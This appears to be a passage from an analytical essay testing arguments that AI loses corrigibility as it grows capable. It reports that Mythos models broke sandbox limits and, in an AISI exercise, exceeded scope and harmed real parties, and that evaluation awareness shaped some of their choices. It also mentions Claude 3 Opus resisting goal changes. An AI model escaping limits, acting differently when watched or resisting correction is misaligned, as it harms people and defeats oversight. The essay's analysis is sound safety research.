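| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Staying inside the sandbox is close to one part of corrigibility, since a corrigible system keeps to the limits its overseers set. Mythos 5.2, the newer and stronger model, broke those limits about a twelfth as often as Mythos 5. If better training explains the difference, developers can make an AI both more capable and much better at respecting limits, at least at this level of capability. That counts against a simple version of the claim that AIs become less corrigible as they become more intelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares would point out that their prediction is mainly about AIs much smarter than these.

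The result fits Byrnes's reply well, because he never denied that training could change what systems do. Using a password from outside the sandbox is an action, so evaluators can count it and developers can train against it.

Mythos 5 also misbehaved outside Anthropic's own tests. In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave it a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. In those nine runs, its skills carried over from a simulated target to real ones, but its restraint did not. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect this, though by Carlsmith's standard we should also learn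 from the other 34 runs.

The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. But false beliefs, which Shah thought could defeat any goal, can't be the whole explanation for its behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation and found that the model's justifications for thinking this were invalid. It also frequently went ahead in situations where, when asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed. The researchers found similar but less marked results in models from other companies.

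According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models have behaved better because of improved training or because they are aware of being evaluated. If awareness is the cause, the fall from 39% to 3.1% is much less reassuring.

Evaluation awareness is common enough to serve as an explanation. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that, in testing, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, repeats the figure.

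The 96% is how often the model wondered whether it was being tested, not how often it was pretending. A driver who notices a speed camera may have been keeping to the limit anyway. The figure doesn't show whether the model would have acted differently if it had been sure that nobody was testing it.

Another measurement, though crude, comes a little closer to the corrigibility-meter that Byrnes wished for, because it looks inside the model for the reasons behind an action. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic had an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states go through transcripts of its behaviour. A judge then scored each transcript. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the judge found both that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice it made. The figures for three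 earlier models were between 32% and 36%.

But cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how much, or in which direction, awareness changes the model's behaviour. A model that suspects a test might become more cautious, or more reckless because it thinks nothing is real. Both could happen in the same set of transcripts. Without that estimate, nobody can say how much of the 3.1% would remain if the model believed the situation was real.

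The measurements support the part of Byrnes's difference that concerns actions, but they don't settle the part about motives. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, give some reason to expect that question to stay unsettled for a while. They track the properties that let overseers use an AI's actions and written reasoning to catch it doing something undesirable, and report that many are weakening, some faster than they expected.

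### Telling a relevant difference from an excuse

Any two properties differ in some way, so when a substitution undermines an argument, its defender can always point to a difference between the properties. A relevant difference should meet three conditions before we accept it as a defense of the argument.

First, the defender should state it before seeing the cases it is supposed to explain. Byrnes gave his reply only after Shah substituted intelligence, so it gets little credit for handling that case, but it does get credit for the later ones. Once he said that a property needs something like a loss function to hold it in place, he had to apply the rule to riskiness, and he accepted the awkward result that he couldn't say whether a risky AI would stay risky. Yudkowsky and Soares have a better record here. The supplement says that MIRI had been predicting for well over a decade that AIs would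 resist changes to their goals, and in 2024 an experiment found Claude 3 Opus, an earlier Anthropic model, doing so.

Second, the difference has to bear on a premise. The difference Byrnes identifies bears on line 2 of his template, which says that something must pull the system back, because a loss function does this for capability but not for corrigibility. Corrigibility also differs from capability in concerning a system's relationship with people, but this doesn't bear on any premise. None of the four lines mentions such relationships, and all of them would be just as plausible if corrigibility had nothing to do with people. A defender who thinks this difference matters should add the missing premise and let others test the new argument.

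Third, the difference has to predict something beyond the case it was introduced to explain. The loss-function reply predicts that developers will be able to train away bad behaviour they can count, but will learn little from this about why the AI behaves well. The first prediction has done well so far. To check the second, researchers could compare a model's behaviour in scenarios it takes to be tests and scenarios it takes to be real. If it behaves equally well in both, Byrnes's worry about motives becomes harder to maintain. A defender who would dismiss that result as more good acting should say now what result they would accept as evidence against the worry.

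## Checking the probability of a claim with many parts

Even if every premise in Byrnes's template is true, the conclusion may not follow. The template goes from "any of these million conditions might fail, and each one added makes it less likely that they all hold" to "they very probably don't all hold". But a probability can drop a million times and still be high if the drops are small enough. So the inference depends on how likely each condition is to fail, and on whether the conditions tend to hold or fail together.

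### A million independent parts

Two events are independent if learning that one happened tells you nothing about the other. The chance of both is then the product of their separate chances, so two fair coins both land heads with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. For N independent parts that each hold with probability p,

P(all N hold) = p × p × ... × p = p^N.

Let q = 1 − p be the chance that a single part fails. When q is small, p^N is very close to e^(−qN), where e is about 2.718. The exponent qN is the number of failures we should expect. For a million parts:

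| Chance that each part holds | Expected failures | Chance that all of them hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9999999 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| 0.999999 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 0.99999 | 10 | 0.000045 |

"Any of these conditions might fail" is true in every row. To know which row applies, we would have to distinguish a failure rate of one in ten million from one in a hundred thousand, and nobody has intuitions that precise about a single weight in a neural network. A failure rate of one in a hundred thousand would be impressively low for most things, but here it leaves almost no chance of success, so if the conditions were independent, Byrnes's pessimism would be a sensible default.

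### One cause behind many parts

Now suppose there is a 30% chance that some single mechanism secures every part, and that without it the parts are independent as before. Then

P(all N hold) = 0.3 + 0.7 × p^N.

This is at least 0.3 however large N is. With a million parts and p = 0.99999, it comes to 0.30003 instead of 0.000045.

We can get the same answer by multiplying, as long as each factor is conditional on all the earlier parts having held. If p is 0.5, the first part holds with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. But ten successes in a row would be very surprising without the mechanism, so anyone who saw them should be about 99.8% sure that it exists and give the eleventh part a 99.9% chance. The factors approach 1, and the product levels off at 0.3. Multiplying 0.65 by itself a million times would be a mistake, even though 0.65 is the right probability for each part taken alone.

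Shah made this point in 2020. He wrote that he could argue against "1 + 1 = 2" by calling it an infinite conjunction (1 + 1 is not 3, AND it is not 4, AND so on) and concluding that it can't possibly be true.

Vaniver replied that those claims are all true for the same reason, so making the list longer doesn't make it less plausible. But claiming to be the only person who uses the name "Vaniver" requires checking everyone else's name, and each extra person is another chance to be wrong. Vaniver thought that stability in a network was more like the claim about the name, because a network's dimensions, unlike directions in space, are not interchangeable. Places where things settle are easy to find if gravity is the only force, but much harder to find in a random field of forces.

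Shah answered that the shared reason was his point. Christiano's argument is supposed to cover every dimension at once, because a corrigible AI wants to stay corrigible whichever way it drifts. Byrnes agreed that long conjunctions are not automatically persuasive. He described them as a way to shift the burden of argument to the other side. Perhaps everything is fine, he said, but then there has to be a good reason that covers all the conditions together, just as a single proof shows that 1 + 1 is not N for any N above 2.

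On this reading, Byrnes is asking for a mechanism, and the number of dimensions matters much less than whether the mechanism has gaps. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a mechanism that secures 999,990 of the million conditions, and the other ten are independent and hold with probability 0.5 each. The chance that the mechanism exists and every condition holds is then 0.3 × 0.5^10, or about 0.0003. Byrnes had candidates for the ten, such as changes that damage the AI's ability to monitor itself. His argument depends on whether he is right about those ten, and the other 999,990 add little or nothing to it.

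Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, offered a mock proof that we should almost never encounter a valley. The lowest point of a valley has to be level towards the north, the north-east, the north-north-east, and so on through infinitely many directions. The proof again wrongly treats these conditions as independent. On smooth ground, a point that is level towards the north and the east is level in every direction. Turner added that to know how common valleys are, we have to consider the geology that produced them.

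Byrnes replied that corrigibility is a point specified in advance. Valleys exist, but a randomly generated latitude and longitude probably won't be at the bottom of one. This is a fair answer to Turner, whose example shows that stable points can be common, but not that corrigibility is one of them.

Shah was somewhat persuaded that more dimensions make stability less plausible, but not that they make it implausible. Ecologists and physicists have worked out how much extra dimensions can affect stability in some simple cases.

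### May's condition for a stable ecosystem

In 1972 the theorist Robert May asked whether a large, complex ecosystem would be stable. He imagined S species with steady populations. Left alone, each population would return to its steady level after a disturbance, with a strength d that ecologists call self-regulation. He then let the species affect each other at random. Any given species affects any other with probability C, and the strengths of these effects average zero, with a typical size (standard deviation) of σ. When S is large, the ecosystem is almost certainly stable if

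σ√(SC) < d,

and almost certainly unstable if σ√(SC) is greater than d.

The square root appears because about SC other species affect any given species, some raising its population and some lowering it. These random effects partly cancel, so their combined strength grows with the square root of their number.

Let d = 1, C = 0.1 and σ = 0.2. With 100 species, about ten others affect each one, and σ√(SC) is 0.2 × √10, or 0.63, so the ecosystem is stable. With 400 species, σ√(SC) is 0.2 × √40, or 1.26, so the ecosystem is unstable. The limit for stability is 250 species.

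The ecosystem model is a better argument from dimensions than multiplying a million probabilities. Each species in the model would recover alone, but the ecosystem still fails because of how the species interact. Byrnes had the same worry when he combined three small changes to a network into one.

But large ecosystems do exist, so May's reasoning proves too much as an argument about nature. Akjouj et al. (2024), in *Complex systems in ecology*, contrast the observation that ecosystems with many species persist for a long time with May's assumptions, which include treating the interactions as random. Mazzarisi and Smerlak (2024), in *Complexity-stability relationships in competitive disordered dynamical systems*, extend the observation to everything "from cells to biomes". Ecologists responded by looking for the assumption that fails.

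May suggested one answer himself, using earlier computer simulations. Ecosystems of 12 species with 15% of the possible links were essentially never stable. When the same number of links connected species only within three separate groups of four, 35% of the ecosystems were stable. The groups don't affect each other, so it is correct to multiply their probabilities of being stable. Each group is stable about 70% of the time, and 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 is about 0.35.

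Another answer is that stability depends on the kinds of interaction. In May's model, the effect of foxes on rabbits is unrelated to the effect of rabbits on foxes. In *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, Allesina and Tang (2011) extended his result to pairs with definite relationships and found that the type of relationship makes a large difference. Predator-prey pairs stabilize an ecosystem, because extra rabbits feed extra foxes, which then eat the extra rabbits. If every interaction is of this kind and the strengths follow a bell curve, the left side of May's condition shrinks to about 36% of its value. For the ecosystem of 400 species, it falls from 1.26 to 0.46, so the ecosystem is stable again. Competition and mutual help make an ecosystem less stable.

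Ecologists before May had argued that complexity makes ecosystems more stable. In *Stability of large complex systems*, Hastings concludes that they and May are both right in a sense, given reasonable assumptions about how strongly the species interact. As complexity increases, an ecosystem gets better at recovering from disturbances to its populations, but worse at keeping its overall behaviour when the interactions change. A change to an AI's weights seems closer to a change in the interactions, so this result gives Byrnes some support. May's condition is less general than it looks, because *The stability of large random matrices and their products* gives counterexamples to claims by both May and Hastings.

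### How rarely a random critical point is a minimum

One participant in the 2020 discussion argued that with enough dimensions, everything that might have been a minimum turns out to be a saddle. This claim concerns critical points, where a landscape is level in every direction. The bottom of a valley and a mountain pass are both critical points, but the pass is a saddle because the ground rises in some directions and falls in others. In N dimensions, N numbers called eigenvalues describe how the ground curves along N perpendicular directions at a critical point. The point is a minimum if all N eigenvalues are positive.

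If each eigenvalue were positive or negative on an independent coin flip, the chance of a minimum would be 1 in 2^N. In *Large Deviations of Extreme Eigenvalues of Random Matrices* (2006), Dean and Majumdar calculated the chance for a standard model of random curvature, and it is far smaller. For large N it falls roughly as

e^(−0.2747 × N²).

With 100 dimensions, this probability is about 10^−1193, whereas 100 coins all land heads with probability 10^−30. The formula and the fuller treatment in *Extreme Value Statistics of Eigenvalues of Gaussian Random Matrices* (2008) both give only the leading behaviour, so the true exponent is somewhat different, but the gap is still enormous.

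The eigenvalues are not independent, and their dependence makes it *less* likely that all of them are positive. They repel each other like electric charges on a line. Forcing them all onto the positive side crowds them together, and the difficulty grows with the number of pairs, which is why N² appears. So someone who objects that the parts of a claim are connected also has to show that the parts make each other more likely.

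### What changes in a trained network

Dean and Majumdar's result is about a critical point picked at random, but training uses gradient descent, which moves downhill, and a saddle has a way down. Training can therefore end up at a minimum even if most critical points are saddles, just as rainwater collects in lakes however many mountain passes there are. We can infer little about where training ends up from the rarity of minima among random critical points.

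May's model fails for a different reason. He drew the interactions at random and gave each species its own self-regulation. Training adjusts all the weights together, using one loss that depends on their combined effect, so it also counteracts changes that are harmful only in combination.

These differences help capability, which a loss can reward, much more than corrigibility. Shah himself wrote that a network trained on an objective that doesn't encourage corrigibility certainly won't stay corrigible. For corrigibility, then, neither side knows how often a change in one dimension does irreparable damage or how the damage in different dimensions is related, and the calculation needs both.

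### Silver's six stages

Forecasters also multiply probabilities when they break an event into steps. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the six stages that Silver thought Trump had to pass, from a crowded free-for-all to a possible fight at the party convention. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance of passing each one, and 0.5^6 is 0.0156, or about 2%.

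Trump's win alone doesn't show that the calculation was wrong, because people sometimes win at odds of 50 to 1. The course of the race is better evidence against it. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets, where people bet on the outcome, put his chance at 75%. His success in the early stages was a sign of strengths that would help him in the later ones. He also didn't need to pass the last stage, because he had collected enough delegates to avoid a convention fight.

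Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, apply the same argument to the other candidates. All of them had to survive scrutiny, win early states and collect delegates, so each should also have had a 2% chance. But one of the 17 candidates had to win, and 17 times Silver's 1.56% is only 27%, so the 50% figures can't be right for everyone. They could still have been right for Trump if another candidate had an 80% chance at each stage, and so a 26% chance overall. The evidence from March is therefore a stronger objection to Silver's estimate than this substitution is.

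Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* also criticizes the choice of six stages as arbitrary. With a 50% chance at each stage, Trump's overall chance would have been 6% with four stages and 0.4% with eight.

### The multiple-stage fallacy and the replies to it

Yudkowsky used Silver's forecast to illustrate what he named the multiple-stage fallacy, which means listing the stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a probability, and multiplying until the answer is small. He identified three errors in this method. First, people don't make the later probabilities conditional on the earlier successes, or they do but adjust much less than they would if they had seen those successes happen. Second, they overlook other routes to the same outcome. Third, they avoid extreme probabilities, so adding stages can make the answer as low as they like. Someone who never gives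 a stage more than 90% will get a total below 10% after 22 stages.

His worst example was an estimate by the blogger Jeff Kaufman of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that each of his probabilities was conditional on the earlier steps, that he had looked for other routes without finding a likely one, and that he had wanted cryonics to work. He added that businesses often multiply the probabilities of successive stages to predict how many potential customers will buy, and that this works better than guessing the total.

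Kaufman accepted that it is hard to properly imagine the early stages having gone well. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post showed how this could affect the estimate. Kaufman's figures implied about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would succeed. If they did, a likely explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also improve the odds at most of the later stages. Other commenters objected to the name "multiple-stage fallacy" because it lets people dismiss an estimate for having stages without finding an error in it. Their objection is reasonable, because multiplying is correct when each probability is conditional on the earlier stages having succeeded. Anyone who says an estimate commits the fallacy should identify which probability is too low or which route to the outcome is missing.

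### Carlsmith's six steps to catastrophe

The best-known estimate of this kind for AI is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which considers advanced AI systems that make plans and understand what they could gain from power over people. Each probability below assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
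| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

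The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounded to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

Carlsmith knew about Yudkowsky's criticism and discussed all three errors. He made each probability conditional on the earlier steps. For instance, he put the fourth step as high as 65% because, if the second and third steps held, people would already be building dangerous systems and be tempted to use them. He acknowledged that catastrophe could come by other routes, which makes 5% a lower bound, and said he would add a percentage point or two for them. To check whether the number of steps had lowered the answer, he rewrote the argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is only a weak check, since he deliberately kept his probabilities consistent between the two versions and said he was used to thinking in six steps.

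The more serious problem is that small changes to the steps can greatly change the product. When Carlsmith entered low and high estimates for each step, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Raising the first five probabilities to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% would double the result to 10.4%, though no step changes by more than 12 points. Someone who now takes the first two steps for granted, after five more years of progress in AI, gets 9.9% without changing the other four. So the 2022 revision need not reflect a large change of mind, and the original 5% was never precise enough to reassure anyone. The table is more useful for locating disagreements, because two people who arrive at 1% and 40% can look for the rows where they differ.

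Multiplication can also make the risk look too high. Suppose 24 things will change once AI is too powerful to correct, and developers must handle every one of them at the first attempt. If they have a 95% chance of handling each change, multiplying gives only a 29% chance of handling them all. For a 90% chance overall, they would need about 99.6% on each. Claiming 99.6% would be overconfident if the 24 problems were unrelated, but it might not be if one good method solved most of them.

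Lists of separate dangers can mislead in a similar way. If ten independent routes to disaster each have a 10% chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is 65%. That total is too high if the same precaution would block several routes, or if the person making the list assigned 10% to some routes only because 1% felt too confident.

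## Deciding how much a failed test refutes

Suppose the new term fits every blank, the premises look true of it, and everyone agrees that the conclusion is false. The parallel argument has failed, and the target argument probably has a fault too, since both follow the same template. How much that matters depends on what the fault is and how sure we can be that the two arguments share it.

### Three faults the target argument might have

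According to Mizrahi, people who complain that an argument proves too much could mean any of three things, and they should work out which. His distinctions depend on validity. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true. So an argument with a false conclusion is invalid, has at least one false premise, or both.

On what we can call the false-premise reading, the critic accepts the reasoning and blames a premise:

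1. Suppose the target argument is valid.
2. The parallel argument has the same logical form.
3. So the parallel argument is valid too.
4. But its conclusion is false.
5. So at least one of its premises is false.
6. So at least one of the target argument's premises is false.

One of Mizrahi's examples is G. E. Moore's 1903 argument about the word "good". Moore reasoned that if being good were the same thing as being pleasure, calling pleasure good would be as empty as calling pleasure pleasure. He thought people who call pleasure good mean more than that, so it remains an open question whether pleasure is good. But if we put "water" and "H₂O" in place of "good" and "pleasure", the same reasoning makes it an open question whether water is H₂O, which chemists settled long ago. The faulty premise is probably that a statement joining two names for one thing is empty, since people learned a lot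 from "water is H₂O".

Step 6 doesn't always follow from step 5. "Gold things are valuable, and this ring is gold, so this ring is valuable" is a good argument about a gold ring. If we replace "ring" with "brick", the conclusion is false, but only because the brick isn't gold. The critic has to show that the two arguments share the false premise. Byrnes replied to Shah that they didn't, because training preserves capability and does nothing comparable for corrigibility.

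On the invalid-form reading, the critic accepts the premises and blames the reasoning:

1. Suppose the target argument's premises are true.
2. So the parallel argument's premises are true.
3. But the parallel argument's conclusion is false.
4. So the parallel argument is invalid.
5. So the target argument is invalid.

Step 2 needs checking for the same reason, since a premise can be true of the ring and false of the brick.

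The weak-support reading is for arguments that were never supposed to be valid:

1. The target argument's premises give some reason, short of proof, to believe its conclusion.
2. So the parallel argument's premises give some reason, short of proof, to believe its conclusion.
3. But the parallel argument's conclusion is implausible.
4. So the target argument's premises leave its conclusion unsettled.

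Step 1 already included the admission that the reasons fall short of proof. Step 4 goes further because Mizrahi calls the implausible parallel a "defeater", which is something that cancels the force a reason seemed to have. The target argument's premises therefore support its conclusion less than they appeared to.

Philosophers call an argument inductive if its premises are supposed to make the conclusion likely without guaranteeing it. Most arguments about AI risk are inductive, including Byrnes's, whose template ends in "very probably". The weak-support reading fits them best, but it is the hardest to apply, because a good inductive argument can have a false conclusion. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain may have reasoned well even if the day is dry, but a year of dry days after such forecasts would count against the forecaster's reasoning. Shah's capability example is more like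 the dry year, since many models have stayed capable through further training.

### Finding a fault without locating it

Juthe (2008), in *Refutation by Parallel Argument*, treats the method as an argument by analogy between two arguments, where each part of the target argument has a counterpart in the parallel argument. The parallel argument plainly gives no good reason to believe its conclusion, so the target argument doesn't either. The strength of the refutation depends on how clearly the two arguments match, the parallel argument's premises are true, and its conclusion is false.

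One of his examples is the argument that there are probably no moral principles because people can't agree on what they are. People can also disagree about the exact height of a mountain, but nobody concludes that it has no height. A defender of the argument would probably reply that we can measure mountains.

Juthe rejects the common view that the two arguments must have the same logical form. His main evidence is an argument that the philosopher Henry Sidgwick set out but did not endorse:

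1. The most reasonable thing for me to do is always whatever will bring me the most happiness over my life.
2. The most reasonable thing for me to do is always whatever morality demands.
3. If the universe has no moral government, doing what morality demands will not always bring me the most happiness.
4. So the universe has a moral government, which means a god or something like one.

J. L. Mackie replied with a story about a general. If the enemy is advancing in overwhelming strength, the general's army must withdraw or be destroyed. He must not let it be destroyed, but he must not withdraw either, because that would let down his allies. He concludes that the enemy is not advancing in overwhelming strength.

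The general's reasoning is hopeless, yet Sidgwick's four lines are valid as they stand. Juthe infers that Sidgwick's argument has a hidden false premise, probably that we can settle the facts by considering what it would be rational to do. He thinks Mackie's story would refute the argument even if nobody could state this premise.

"Hidden premise" is a slightly odd name for the mistake, because a valid argument doesn't need another premise. The mistake may be better described as accepting both lines 1 and 2, since nobody can be sure of both without already knowing whether the universe has a moral government. But Juthe is right that we can see the mistake in the general's case before we can describe it in Sidgwick's. Someone could easily make the same mistake about AI, by reasoning that advanced AI can't be very dangerous because, if it were, we would have to stop building it, and stopping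 is out of the question.

If a critic can't name the fault in an argument, its defender can reply that the two cases are simply different. Alhambra (2024), in *Argumentation by Analogy as a Comparison of Argumentative Relationships*, discusses Edward Snowden's answer to people who don't fear surveillance because they have nothing to hide. Snowden compared them to people who don't care about free speech because they have nothing to say. For Alhambra, the relation between the reason and the claim has to be the same in both arguments, so the difference between privacy and speech doesn't matter, though it may matter a good deal in a heated debate.

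Juthe suggests another approach when an opponent will seize on any difference between the cases. A Swedish newspaper, also writing about surveillance, asked its readers why they lock the toilet door. We can treat locking the door as a counterexample to the general principle that people with nothing to hide have no reason to object to being watched. The defender then has to state a better principle, because pointing out that toilets differ from the internet doesn't save the original one.

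Similarly, capability is a counterexample to the principle that a system will probably lose any property it can drift away from in a million directions. Byrnes therefore needed a narrower principle, and he supplied one by restricting his claim to properties that no loss function can hold in place.

### Why the same form can be strong in one case and weak in another

A deductive argument can be valid because of its form alone. For example, "all metals conduct electricity" and "copper is a metal" together imply that copper conducts electricity. If we replace "metal" with "poet", "conduct electricity" with "tell lies" and "copper" with "Anna" throughout, the new argument is just as valid. Its premises may be false, but if they are true, Anna tells lies. Any uniform substitution of this kind preserves validity, because validity depends only on the words that stay in place, such as "all" and "is".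 A single substitution that gave true premises and a false conclusion would therefore show that the form is invalid.

Inductive strength does not survive substitution. Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, compares two inferences:

- Some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do.
- Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do.

The inferences about bismuth and wax have the same form, but the one about wax is weak. Chemists rely on inferences like the one about bismuth whenever they publish an element's melting point after measuring a few samples. Norton's explanation is that samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. Even the generalization about elements has exceptions, since sulphur comes in several forms with different melting points.

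Allowing the form only for uniform kinds of thing doesn't repair it, because we then have to explain what "uniform" means. If we mention facts about bismuth and wax, the rule no longer applies to everything, and if we don't, "uniform" just means "the kind of thing this inference works for". Norton concludes that "All induction is local", meaning that no form of inductive argument is good everywhere and that particular facts about a subject justify the inductions people make about it.

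The philosopher Nelson Goodman had given a stranger example in *The New Riddle of Induction*. He invented the word "grue". Something is grue if people examine it before a certain time and it is green, or if they don't and it is blue. Let the time be the end of this year. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green, and so it is also grue. Now take this template:

1. Every emerald examined so far is ____.
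2. So the emeralds that people first examine next year will be ____.

With "green" in the blanks, this is an ordinary prediction. With "grue", the premise is just as true, but the conclusion is that next year's emeralds will be blue.

"Grue" can seem like a trick word because its definition includes a date. Goodman answered that whether a definition needs a date depends on which words we start with. If "bleen" is the reverse of "grue", meaning blue for things examined before the end of the year and green for the rest, then people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green". According to *On the Equivalence of Goodman's and Hempel's Paradoxes*, the example eventually persuaded Carl Hempel, who had tried to define evidential support by form alone, that no purely formal theory could be adequate.

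Grue also shows a limit of the substitution test. If one false conclusion were enough to refute an inductive argument, grue would refute every prediction based on experience, including the good ones. A failed substitution shows only that the argument's form is not enough to support its conclusion. The argument must also rely on some fact about its subject, and its defender should say what that fact is.

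Philosophers still dispute Norton's theory. *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* (Peden, 2021) discusses a challenge from Richard Dawid, who describes a case where an induction seems reasonable although no local fact could justify it. Even if Dawid is right about that case, the inferences about bismuth and wax still have the same form but different strengths.

The local fact in Byrnes's argument is that nobody knows how to write a loss function for corrigibility. This may be a good reason to worry, but it is a fact about training and would be just as worrying for a network with a thousand weights as for one with a million.

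### When an invalid argument can't be proved invalid

Even for deductive arguments, the last step of the invalid-form reading can fail, because an argument with an invalid form can still be valid. The philosopher Gerald Massey pointed out in 1975 that one argument can have several forms. Botting (2014), in *A good argument that bad arguments are bad*, gives the example "Roses are red and Einstein was a genius, so Einstein was a genius." If we treat the premise as a single unit, the form is "p, so q", which is invalid. But if we split the premise into its two claims, the form is "p and q, so q", which is valid, and one valid form is enough to make the argument valid.

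We can prove an argument valid by finding one valid form. To prove it invalid, we would have to show that it has no valid form in any system of logic, including systems nobody has invented yet. This is Massey's asymmetry thesis, which Finocchiaro (2005) summarizes in *Asymmetries in Argumentation and Evaluation* as the view that we can argue well that good arguments are good, but not that bad ones are bad.

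Massey allowed one exception. An argument with true premises and a false conclusion is invalid, whatever its form. This shows that the parallel argument is invalid, because the critic chose it for its false conclusion, but it doesn't show that the target argument is invalid, because the target's conclusion is still in dispute.

An example adapted from Krabbe, in *Can we ever pin one down to a formal fallacy?*, shows how a critic could wrongly reject a valid argument. The argument is that everyone does whatever Simon does, and everyone is doing a handspring, so Simon is doing a handspring. A critic might answer with a parallel argument that every number divisible by 4 is even, and 6 is even, so 6 is divisible by 4. This second argument is invalid, and on one analysis it has the same form as the first. But the handspring argument is valid, because if everyone is doing a handspring, Simon must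 be too, whether or not the first premise is true.

In *Four Reasons There are No Fallacies?*, one of several replies to Massey, Govier (1987) accepts that an invalid form proves nothing unless it captures everything the argument relies on, but thinks people who understand an argument can often tell whether it does. Two logicians had dismissed an argument as invalid because it had the form "A, B, so not C". Govier replied that "this table is brown, and brown things aren't green, so this table isn't green" has the same form and is valid. The form leaves out the connection between the colours, just as the parallel about the number 6 leaves out the fact that "everyone" includes Simon. Govier's answer relies on judgement rather than proof, which seems right for AI risk, where people mostly argue in ordinary language and rarely agree on a formal version.

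Bowles (1999), in *The Asymmetry Thesis and the Diversity of "Invalid" Argument-Forms*, argues that Massey generalized from too few forms. Some forms do make ordinary arguments invalid. For example, no other form would make "no logic papers are too long, so this logic paper is too long" valid.

Krabbe recommends the more direct method of imagining a situation in which the target argument's own premises are true and its conclusion is false. He applies it to one of Massey's examples: if Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, then Pittsburgh is not; Pittsburgh is not the capital; so Harrisburg is. All three statements are true, so Massey's exception doesn't help. But if Philadelphia were the capital, the premises would still be true and the conclusion would be false. This shows that the argument is invalid without a search through its possible forms.

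Krabbe considers a parallel argument less direct than describing a case where the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Describing such a case is also useful outside deductive logic. For example, a critic of Byrnes can describe a corrigible system in which one very dependable mechanism secures all million conditions, so that his premises are true but the system will probably stay corrigible. Nobody then has to debate whether capability is a fair comparison. But the critic does have to show that such a mechanism is likely, because a mere possibility doesn't refute a claim about what will probably happen.

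Botting accepts most of Massey's thesis but denies that it matters much. Showing that an argument has an invalid form may not prove it invalid, but it is evidence that it is. The evidence is strong for "roses are red, so Einstein was a genius", because it is hard to see what other form it could have, and weaker for more complicated arguments. When the conclusion is false, either the reasoning is bad or a premise is false, and an invalid form should make us more confident that the reasoning is bad. Botting treats this as updating probabilities, and we can treat a failed substitution the same way.

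### Putting numbers on a failed test

A template is reliable here if it seldom leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Suppose we are 60% confident before the test that a template is reliable. Suppose also that a reliable template gives a false conclusion 10% of the time and an unreliable one 50% of the time.

Now imagine 1,000 templates like this one. About 600 are reliable, and 60 of those give a false conclusion when we test them. The other 400 are unreliable, and 200 of those give a false conclusion. So of the 260 templates that fail, 60 are reliable, and our confidence after one failure should be

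0.6 × 0.1 / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.06 / 0.26 ≈ 0.23.

If we test the 260 again with an independent substitute, 6 of the reliable ones and 100 of the unreliable ones fail. Our confidence that any one of these failures is reliable falls to 6/106, or about 0.06.

The substitutes must be independent. Shah's "intelligent" and "powerful" both describe capability, so if the template fails for one, it will almost certainly fail for the other, and counting both would count one failure twice. A better second test would use a property that systems keep for a reason other than capability.

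These figures also assume that the premises are true of the substitute. Suppose there is a 70% chance that one of them isn't. In that case the result tells us nothing about the template, and we can say that the conclusion comes out false half the time whether the template is reliable or not. The chance of a false conclusion from a reliable template is then

0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.38,

and from an unreliable one it is still 0.5. After one failure, confidence is 0.228 / (0.228 + 0.2), or about 0.53.

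| Result of testing | Confidence that the template is reliable |
|---|---|
| No test yet | 0.60 |
| One failure, premises certainly true | 0.23 |
| Two independent failures, premises certainly true | 0.06 |
| One failure, 70% chance of a false premise | 0.53 |
| Two independent failures, each with a separate 70% chance of a false premise | 0.46 |

With these numbers, it takes six doubtful failures to lower our confidence as much as one clean failure does. So a critic usually gains more by checking the premises of one good substitute than by collecting five more. Someone who finds Byrnes's reply about loss functions fairly convincing should treat Shah's capability example as a doubtful failure and lose only a little confidence in the template.

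The inputs are invented, and different inputs would give different answers. Norton counts Bayes's theorem, the rule behind this calculation, as another universal template that works only where the facts support it. Here we would need to know how often arguments like this one mislead people, and nobody has kept a record of that.

### What happens to belief in the conclusion

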